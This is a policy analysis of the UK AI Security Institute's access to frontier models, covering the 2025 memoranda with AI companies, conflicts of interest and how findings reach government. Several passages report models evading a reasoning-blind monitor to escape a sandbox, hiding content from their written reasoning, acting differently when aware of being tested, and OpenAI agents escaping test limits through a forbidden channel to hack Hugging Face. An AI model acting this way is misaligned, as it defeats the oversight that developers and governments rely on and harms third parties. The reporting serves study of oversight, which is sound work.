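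A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its results look worse than they should. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the situation as a simulation while doing things it might have avoided if it had treated the people as real. Officials therefore need to know which way this awareness pushed the model in each test, because they cannot correct for it by assuming that every model is a bit more dangerous than its score.

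A model's written reasoning can give testers some clues, but AISI's December findings suggest that this method is becoming less reliable. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. This means that more of the model's reasoning can take place where testers cannot read it, though it does not show that the model can plan an attack silently.

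The researchers also told models to leave particular information out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and did not measure how often models do it without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. An automated monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs overall. If it refused at that rate in this sandbox too, it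 escaped unnoticed in about 16 of every 100 runs. The 45 per cent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who has found a way round the refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The newest model in the experiment, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts, a lower rate than Mythos 5.2's but still more than twice the earlier one. AISI did not say which company had developed DERWENT, so it may come from the same developer as Mythos 5.2. Google DeepMind also said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI found a marked decline in how well its monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

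In May 2026, AISI warned that overseeing AI systems would probably get harder. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They could track this partly because AISI was testing models before release. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

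## What the 2025 memoranda of understanding say

Most of the terms on which AISI ran these tests are private, but in 2025 the government published memoranda of understanding with the three companies that had made the June 2023 pledge. They are short and mostly concern the use of AI in public services and British economic growth. AISI appears in one bullet point in each of the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda, and in two sentences of the Google DeepMind one.

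### The four texts side by side

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July. The government published DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) on 11 December, after Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle.

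In June the department had also reached an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models. Cohere took no part in the 2023 pledge or the Bletchley testing statement, so DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) gives some idea of what the department would offer any AI company it wanted to work with.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | Cohere, June 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
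|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Kyle and Amodei | No names in the published text | Kyle and Sam Altman, according to OpenAI | Kendall and Demis Hassabis; the corporate party is Google LLC |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Legal status | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |
| AISI's access to models | No clause | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
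| Information and research | Existing research with AISI continues; data on how people use Claude | May explore research with AISI | May develop a new information sharing programme | Exchange on capabilities, accelerating progress, economic effects and security risks |
| Public services | Explore better online access to government information | Explore tools for administration and data analysis; defence | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to build a version of Gemini for England's school curriculum |
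| Infrastructure | Explore supply chains and future infrastructure | No clause | Identify ways to build it, possibly in AI Growth Zones | Support automated laboratories |

### How firm the wording is

Anthropic and DSIT agreed to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI, to understand what AI systems can do and to reduce the security risks. The clause commits them to nothing new and does not describe the existing collaboration. AISI had tested at least one unreleased Claude model by February 2025, so the promise had some value if "research collaboration" covered such tests. Anthropic seems to have thought it did, because its announcement of the memorandum referred to continuing to "research and evaluate" capabilities with the institute. But Anthropic could release a model without AISI testing it and still keep the promise, as long as the two were working together on something.

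OpenAI agreed to less. Its work with the government on risks "may include" expanding its partnership with AISI "to include the development of" a technical information sharing programme. Even if both sides did all of this, the programme would only be under development. OpenAI (2025) accurately described the memorandum as containing "non-binding commitments to explore". The clause may have taken little negotiation, since it goes on to mention knowledge of "evolving model capabilities and risks", research collaborations and safeguards in wording very similar to what DSIT had used with Cohere five weeks earlier.

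The Cohere memorandum does contain one firm sentence on access to models, under which the company "will provide" its latest models and expert support to researchers on two government fellowship programmes. The fellows are there to use AI for research, not to test the models for dangers. Still, the sentence shows that DSIT could write a clear access clause for named recipients when it wanted one.

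Only Google DeepMind's memorandum explicitly gives AISI access to models. The company agreed to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models". Sunak's phrase in June 2023 was "early or priority access", but this clause omits "early". Read literally, it does not require access before release.

Another part of the same document supports this reading. British scientists are to get "priority access" to Google DeepMind's AI tools for research, including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. These tools already existed, so "priority" cannot mean "before release" here. The word "technical" may improve on the old pledge, since it suggests more than a login, but the memorandum does not define it.

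The clause on information is probably more valuable. Google DeepMind agreed to an "enhanced technical information exchange" with AISI that includes "indicators of accelerating AI progress". AISI can measure a finished model's capabilities, but it cannot see from the outside how much of a company's research AI already does, or how soon the next model will be ready. The memorandum does not list the indicators, so the company could choose the ones that suit it.

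On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a separate memorandum on research. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), says it will share access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared access to data and ideas but not models. Both announcements list research on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. Google DeepMind's adds a third subject, the possibility that a model harms people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly. Neither announcement reproduces the memorandum, so it is unclear whether AISI left out models for brevity or because the memorandum promises less than the company's summary suggests.

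The wording of the memoranda does not reliably show how much access AISI had at the time. OpenAI signed the weakest clause, but AISI acknowledged that the company was giving it non-public tools and details of the company's safeguards during 2025. Google DeepMind signed the strongest clause nine months after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without letting AISI test it first. Google DeepMind may have wanted a visible commitment after the parliamentarians' complaint in August, or DSIT may have been asking for more by December.

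None of the memoranda sets a deadline before release by which AISI must receive a model, which in practice is the most important omission. A useful clause would give AISI enough days for its slower tests and define "release", since Google and its critics had just disagreed over whether an "experimental" launch counted. The memoranda also don't mention helpful-only versions, fine-tuning or control over the safeguards, although AISI had publicly asked for all of these.

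### The binding agreements in the background

The Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI memoranda are all "without prejudice to any binding agreements", while the Google DeepMind text refers to "any existing or future binding agreements". Both phrases mean that the memorandum does not change the parties' rights and duties under other contracts. Neither proves that such contracts exist, because of the word "any".

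The separate agreements are probably AISI's access agreements with the developers and the government's commercial arrangements with them. By July 2025, according to OpenAI, the government had used the company's models to build a chatbot that advises small businesses and several of the tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. The Google DeepMind memorandum also requires a separate agreement before the parties process any personal data.

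No access agreement between AISI and a developer seems to be public, and it isn't clear that any is legally binding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as "relying on the goodwill of frontier labs", which would be hard to explain if a contract obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to submit every new model.

Confidentiality is the most likely subject of a binding agreement. A company that hands over an unreleased model would want a promise of secrecy that it can enforce in court, and AISI's code names and lists of approved staff would fit such a promise. If this guess is right, the companies can legally hold AISI to secrecy, even though AISI has no legal right to access their models.

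### One department with three jobs

In 2025 DSIT tested these companies' models through AISI, sought their investment, and was becoming their customer through the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. The memoranda covered all three relationships. In its memorandum, Google DeepMind also committed to supporting a technology deal between the British and American governments. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* lists cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, alongside promoting exports of chips, data centres and models.

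These jobs could interfere with one another even if nobody acts corruptly. AISI might discover a serious weakness in Claude a month before the government launches a public service that depends on it. The secretary of state who receives the finding is also responsible for the service, and publishing the finding would embarrass the department. A company may expect that giving AISI generous access will count in its favour when DSIT next awards a contract. Ministers may also be reluctant to criticise a company for withholding a model if they hope the company will build a data centre in Britain.

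Most of the criticism in July 2025 was about secrecy and dependence. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wanted more openness about how the relationship with OpenAI would work. She recalled the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted innocent people using evidence from faulty software. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership*, saw the deal as a "credulous approach to big tech's increasingly dodgy sales pitch".

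DSIT told Computing that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any procurement would follow the usual processes. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda contain the garbled sentence "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing has no effect on who wins a contract. The later memorandum with Google DeepMind is much clearer. Under it, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition, neither side has to pursue a commercial deal, and neither intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a future procurement.

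### The GOV.UK assistant

The contract for an AI assistant on GOV.UK is the best case for judging these assurances. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), published on 18 August, invited bids for an assistant to guide people through major life events, starting with finding work. The competition was open, with bids due 25 days later, and DSIT would choose the winner on a technical evaluation. The department estimated the contract's value at £0, which suggests it expected the winner to work for free.

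Anthropic won the competition and announced the result in January 2026. The open competition and the lack of a fee count against the idea that DSIT was rewarding a company for cooperating with AISI, but they don't settle the question. The notice marks the contract as suitable for small companies and charities, but few of them can afford to build a government service for a year without payment. A large AI company can treat the cost as marketing or as an investment in later contracts.

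Anthropic also had a head start, because its February memorandum was about the same subject, helping people find government information and services online. It had therefore been discussing the problem with DSIT for six months before anyone else could bid. Anthropic's announcement called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of that work. The company had reasons to connect the two, but if it is right, the memorandum did have some bearing on the contract, whatever the sentence about procurement was meant to achieve.

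In the same announcement, Anthropic mentioned AISI's testing and wrote that the safeguards and evaluation methods it develops with the institute inform how it deploys Claude in the public sector. A government that uses a model has good reason to want its own experts to have tested it. The company also promised that its engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could maintain the assistant independently. That would reduce the government's dependence on Anthropic's staff, though the assistant would still run on Anthropic's model.

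In 2026, AISI published its report on the July incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 with two months left in the contract's planned first year. This is the strongest evidence that the contract did not make AISI timid, since a body anxious to protect a supplier would have been unlikely to publish it. However, AISI also had to explain its own part in the incident, and outsiders can't know what it has decided not to publish about other models.

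The argument continued after DSIT was broken up in July 2026. AISI, which tests the models, moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service, which is building the assistant, moved to the culture department, so the two no longer answer to the same secretary of state. But the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service. Narayan, the AI minister, now works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

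### Sunak and Clifford join Anthropic

In 2025 Rishi Sunak took a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). In its letter to him, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee said there was a "reasonable concern" that the appointment could seem to give Anthropic unfair access and influence at a time of heavy lobbying over AI regulation. It did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office.

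Under ACOBA's conditions, for two years after leaving office Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and could never use privileged information from his time as a minister. Sunak told the committee that he would have no contact with the government in the role and would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing.

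The committee's account of Sunak's dealings with Anthropic mentions the Downing Street meeting of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit, but not the June 2023 pledge. The Cabinet Office told the committee that agreements between Anthropic and the government came after Sunak had left office, and cited the memorandum and a research coalition from July 2025. That is true of the signed documents but leaves out the better-known pledge.

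The omission may not have changed the result. Sunak had asked Anthropic for something in 2023, which makes the job look less like a reward. But he also chose to rely on voluntary access rather than propose a law, which benefited the companies. ACOBA did recognise in general terms that his policies might have helped Anthropic. The two-year conditions expired in July 2026. The separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying applies as long as he remains an MP.

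Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused a sharper dispute. Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying role at the company in 2026 and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having Clifford withdraw from particular decisions.

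ARIA does not test Anthropic's models, so Onwurah's complaint is not about AISI. But two of the people who did most to set up the voluntary system now work for one of the companies in it. Even if both act properly, this makes it harder for ministers to persuade the public that the government negotiated with the companies at arm's length.

### What the memoranda had produced by late 2026

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. Narayan's reply, in Hansard, did not name any. He referred the MP to the published texts and gave examples of work in progress: Anthropic was developing the GOV.UK assistant, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice to help businesses with AI. He gave no example from Google DeepMind, whose memorandum was only three months old.

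Narayan added that AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic each deal with "dozens" of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. This figure is more useful than anything in the memoranda, but he did not attribute it to them. AISI had been finding weaknesses in both companies' models before the companies signed.

Five days later, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the reply to a freedom of information request by Valliance, an AI consultancy. DSIT had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum" with OpenAI. The reply covers only DSIT, so it does not contradict what Narayan had told Parliament about the Ministry of Justice. It also leaves open whether OpenAI and AISI had exchanged more information, which would not count as a trial. OpenAI had promised only to explore possibilities, so the lack of trials, though disappointing, did not break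 that promise.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and AISI ever set up their information sharing programme, which Narayan did not mention in March. OpenAI did extend its work with the institute through the Alignment Project, the research coalition that Anthropic had joined the previous July. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced in February that OpenAI and Microsoft were joining it.

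Google DeepMind's access clause is also difficult to check. In January 2026 an MP assumed that the company had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Hansard, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test. He did not dispute the assumption about Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025, so Google seems to have resumed giving AISI early access before it signed the memorandum.

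The memoranda did little to protect the UK's access in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later that month, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It dropped the request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

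Neither event clearly broke a memorandum. Anthropic had agreed to continue a research collaboration and did so. OpenAI had not promised access. Even Google DeepMind could have complied with a request like the White House's and argued that AISI still had priority over everyone except the American government.

### The Microsoft agreement

In May 2026 AISI reached an agreement with Microsoft, which had taken part in the Bletchley testing session but had not signed a memorandum with DSIT in 2025. Microsoft made a parallel agreement with CAISI at the same time. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the British partnership covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, as well as research on how conversational AI systems deal with users "in sensitive contexts". The announcement contains nothing about access to unreleased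 models.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* goes a little further, stating that the company's agreements with the two institutes include "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models". It does not specify whether this testing would happen before release. Its more detailed description of the British agreement refers only to research, in much the same terms as AISI's description.

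ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* turned this into a much stronger promise by reporting that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to hand over their models to both institutes for "pre-deployment testing". Neither Microsoft's announcement nor AISI's supports that claim about Microsoft, though the company may have agreed to it in private. The article also combines the two countries' arrangements, so a reader could easily conclude that Britain had obtained whatever the United States had.

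The Microsoft announcements at least keep testing apart from sales, since neither mentions public services or data centres. DSIT returned to the broader format in June with its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), signed with a company that makes artificial voices. The memorandum's clause on AISI is more concrete than those of 2025 because it names the studies that the partners will carry out, including one on whether people can recognise an AI-generated voice. AISI and ElevenLabs had begun working together four months earlier, which probably made it easier to specify the work.

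## Information from outside the tests, and what stays secret

Officials learn little from the tests or the memoranda about what a company does before it has a model to hand over. They can't see when the company will train its next model, how much computing power it has set aside, or whether its staff already use a better model than the public has, as OpenAI's staff did while testing GPT-4.

| What officials might want to know | What they can work out for themselves | What the company would have to tell them |
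|---|---|---|
| What a new model can do | Its test results, once they have the model | Whether a stronger model exists |
| How much computing power the company has | A rough estimate from data centres, chip purchases and accounts | How much of it will go into the next model |
| When new capabilities will arrive | A projection from earlier models | Planned dates and early training results |
| How far AI speeds up the company's research | How well a model does research tasks by itself | How staff use it and how much sooner projects finish |
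| Whether the company controls the AI agents it uses internally | Very little | What the agents may do and what has gone wrong |

The effect of AI on a company's own research is especially hard to estimate from outside because it depends on how the researchers spend their time, which only the company knows. AISI could measure, for example, that a model makes programming ten times faster. If programming takes up 40 per cent of a research project, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. If programming takes up 80 per cent, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast.

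According to UK AISI's list of posts, the institute funded the research group Epoch AI in 2024 to interview AI researchers about the automation of AI research and how to test for it. The researchers' predictions differed. Officials can learn the range of expert opinion from interviews like these, but not what any one company is doing.

### What the companies tell officials

Officials can read the companies' published safety policies. Before the Bletchley summit the government encouraged developers to publish them, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* said this would show the public how companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments and let developers learn from one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded with general accounts of their safety practices, including how they gave outsiders access. Officials can check some of these claims. If a company writes that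 governments test its models before release, AISI knows whether it received them. But officials can't tell from a published policy whether engineers follow the company's internal rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the British system.

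Executives also talk to ministers directly. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November and planned to speak to Altman within days, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper does not report what they told him. A chief executive can tell a prime minister things that no test would reveal, such as when the next model is due, but the prime minister has no immediate way to check them. Executives have a reason to make progress sound fast if they want regulation, or to play it down if they oppose it. Officials can compare rival companies' accounts and later see whether the models arrived on time.

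The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches" and let it support their decisions about safety. It does not say whether this includes training plans or computing budgets. Its access to information about safeguards is the best documented. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI details of theirs in 2025. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking companies' internal monitors, which are systems for detecting bad behaviour by AI.

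Officials did not have to rely entirely on a company's description of its monitors. If a company said its monitor would catch an agent that hid malicious code in a software update, for example, AISI's testers could try to get such an update past it. They would still depend on the company to tell them whether it used the monitor on all its agents or only some.

Usage data is less sensitive. Anthropic's memorandum with DSIT covers data on how people use Claude, which the company publishes in its Economic Index. The first edition, in February 2025, sorted about a million conversations by the kind of work involved. This helps officials see which occupations AI is changing, but it does not show how Anthropic's own researchers use an unreleased model. Anthropic does the sorting, and officials could not fully check it without reading customers' conversations. They can compare the results with other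 evidence, including AISI's 2026 analysis of 177,000 tools made for AI agents.

Some of AISI's knowledge comes from the people it hires. Jade Leung, its vice-chair, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to find better algorithms, and so has seen firsthand how AI can contribute to research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

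Former employees know how a company makes decisions and what documents it is likely to have, so they know what to ask for. They may still owe their old employer confidentiality, and what they know goes out of date quickly. Officials can check their accounts against those of colleagues from other companies. Current employees could tell the government much more, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that whistleblowers have too little protection.

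### Incidents inside a company

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use. Onwurah described the episode in her September letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published, and asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate.

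In March, an MP had asked how AISI systematically receives information on incidents in critical national infrastructure. Narayan replied, according to Hansard, that AISI's "close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing". He did not name a reporting system or any duty to report. His answer suggests that AISI hears about incidents when companies choose to mention them.

Officials have a better chance of checking an incident that harms somebody outside the company. Hugging Face could examine its own systems and compare what it found with OpenAI's account. If an agent had instead deleted a colleague's safety experiment or copied files to another machine inside OpenAI, officials would have had no outside victim to ask.

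### Why access at release can come too late

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a serious problem for a system built around tests before release.

A company might finish training a model in January, plan to release it in July, and in the meantime let it write code, run experiments and use internal systems. If AISI got the model in mid-June and tested it for two weeks, those tests might well protect the public from July onwards. But a model that tended to sabotage research or tried to copy itself out of the company would already have had more than five months to do so, and a thief would have had just as long to steal it.

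A long gap also leaves officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do. AISI's findings of May 2026 are consistent with the length of cyber task a model can complete doubling every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead of the best public one could complete tasks nearly three times as long. Officials can make this projection themselves, but they need the company to tell them whether such a model exists.

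The delay matters more when a company uses each model to build the next. A model with a hidden fault could write some of the code or choose some of the training data for its successor before any outsider had examined the first model. AISI warned in a letter to Burnham, reported by The Straits Times, that companies' growing use of AI to build new models had brought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

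AISI could hardly have learned how companies build their next models just by testing finished ones, so the letter is decent evidence that officials get information in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the information was privileged, because AI companies also talk publicly about using AI in their research.

One remedy is to put evaluators inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces before release, but the risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, staff and documents. Chief executives of frontier companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments.

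GovAI recommends that assessments start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. An evaluator at the imaginary company above could ask in February what the new model was allowed to access, and then check the permissions.

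This would fill many of the gaps in officials' knowledge, but only if the company showed the evaluators the right systems and either AISI took part or the evaluators shared their findings with it. AISI's October paper does not try to impose such access, and says that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI wants to develop best practice with the industry, which could later inform formal technical standards.

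### What reaches ministers and Parliament

Ministers and other parts of government are the most likely to see AISI's results. According to Hansard, Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build an evidence base "to inform government decision making". His March answer said that AISI shares its insights with departments to help them manage risks to critical national infrastructure. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI's findings also inform daily dealings with companies, national security partners and international counterparts. These statements do not show how detailed the shared information is.

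AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) gives a better idea. Downing Street published the four-page letter, dated 29 November, the next day, and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. In it AISI told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. That was a blunt message for a prime minister who was also trying to promote the benefits of AI. However, AISI may have written the letter with publication in mind, and its confidential reports on particular models could look quite different.

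Parliament usually gets less information. In January 2025 Kyle sent Onwurah the final International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chaired (Kyle, 2025). It was useful to the committee, but MPs could not learn from it how a company had responded to AISI's tests. A minister also told the Commons that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, and with Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to a full evaluation.

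DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 is not much more informative. The only specific achievement it gives for AISI in its account of the department's results is the publication of the Frontier AI Trends Report. The department's only key indicator for "technology you can trust" is the proportion of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68 to 66 per cent in the latest survey. That indicator does not measure whether AISI's work made any model safer. The ten principal risks DSIT listed to its work include the sudden closure of a research university but not the loss of access to frontier models.

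MPs had trouble even arranging to meet AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, complained that the meeting his committee had requested in July for its inquiry into AI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The institute had a difficult summer, with a change of department and the incident in its own cyber tests, but those events also gave MPs more reason to question it.

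Burnham was more forthcoming in November. He quoted AISI's warning in person and sent a separate letter on AI to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Downing Street published the letter as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). MPs could now question him about AISI's overall judgement, but they still had no list of its findings on each model and the companies' responses.

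### What allied governments receive

Britain's closest arrangement is with the United States and includes joint tests and an agreement to share access to models. AISI's other agreements focus more on research and methods. AISI says it agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to collaborate on best practice and share research findings, and published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI in June.

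It also belongs to an international network with members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, where members compared evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. They also completed their first joint guidance on best practice.

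These tools and guidance help another government run better tests on the models it has, but they do not necessarily give it AISI's results for a model that is still secret. A company that trusts AISI with an unreleased model may not want nine other members of a network to hear about it. AISI may still pass on some confidential findings, especially about threats to national security, but its public agreements do not specify how much the companies allow it to share.

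### Did the company act on the finding?

TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both are good reasons to withhold details. If AISI finds a phrase that makes a model explain how to grow a virus, publishing the phrase before the company fixes the problem would help the people AISI is trying to stop. A description of how a filter works could help both attackers and competitors.

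Both reasons apply less well to the company's response. Suppose AISI announced, some months after a model's release, that it had reported three serious weaknesses and that the company had fixed two before the release. Readers would not learn how to exploit the third, but knowing that it existed might encourage attackers to look for it, so AISI might have to wait until the company had fixed that one too.

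Computer security has a similar practice, in which researchers who find a flaw in a program often report it privately, give the company time to repair it and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards, according to UK AISI. It may work less well there, because engineers can often repair a software bug by changing a few lines of code, while blocking one jailbreak may leave a slightly different version working.

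Without such a system, outsiders have only general statements, such as Narayan's in Hansard that companies had fixed a "large number" of vulnerabilities before release. This is evidence that the tests had some effect, but he did not say how many vulnerabilities remained. Fixing 30 vulnerabilities would be reassuring if there were 32 in total, but alarming if there were 300.

Publishing both numbers could make the more cooperative company look worse, because testers who have a model for a month will probably find more weaknesses than testers who have it for a day. That company might then offer less access next time. AISI could reduce this risk by publishing how long it had each model and what kind of access it received, but the companies might regard those details as confidential too.

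The most important cases are disagreements between AISI and a company about whether a model is safe enough to release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in such cases. Ministers might hear about a disagreement from AISI, but the public would probably hear about it only if AISI or the company chose to disclose it.

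Outsiders would find even a published result hard to judge without an agreed standard. In January 2025 TIME reported that AISI was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. If AISI published a threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, and a model's score exceeded it, MPs could ask the company what it had changed before release.

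## Who can delay or withdraw access

AISI can lose access to a model if the company decides not to share it or the American government tells the company to wait. In September 2026, AISI apparently did not get access to four new models, probably because of pressure from the American government in each case.

### What a company gains by cooperating

No British law requires a company to show AISI anything, so AISI has to make cooperation worthwhile, which it does by offering expert testing at public expense. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for example, Anthropic let British and American testers examine several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic says the collaboration helped it strengthen its tools against misuse.

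A company that cooperates can also tell customers that a government has examined its model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they launched o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the companies benefit if ministers believe the voluntary system works, because ministers then have less reason to replace it with a law. TIME noted that, from one angle, this makes AISI look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to very rich companies.

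Cooperation is also risky for a developer, because AISI may find a serious fault just before launch, while a rival that never submitted its model can launch on time.

### What refusal costs

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing is the best test so far of what happens to a company that refuses access, and it drew some bad publicity. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

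The British government imposed no visible penalty. People familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Publicly, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", Jones reported.

This restraint fits what Irving had told TIME, that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. TIME also pointed out that the companies' leaders can expand or withdraw an industry that Britain hopes will help its weak economy.

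A company that refuses AISI access also loses its tests, but it can have its model tested elsewhere. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers. Brundage thought AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so Anthropic probably gave up something useful. It could still say that outsiders had examined the model.

The most serious consequence a company could face for withholding access is a new law. When Sandle of Reuters asked about regulation in August 2026, Narayan said the government would consider it if circumstances changed and regulation seemed a better way to protect the public. That gives companies a reason to keep cooperating, but a weak one if they doubt that Parliament will act. The threat is also weaker when several companies withhold models at the US government's request, because ministers then have to blame Washington.

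### How American testers moved to the front

The two governments began as fairly equal partners. UK AISI described their agreement of April 2024 as covering joint tests, shared research, staff exchanges and shared access to models. But neither institute normally holds a model's weights, so neither has a copy to give the other. In practice, the company has to give both institutes access.

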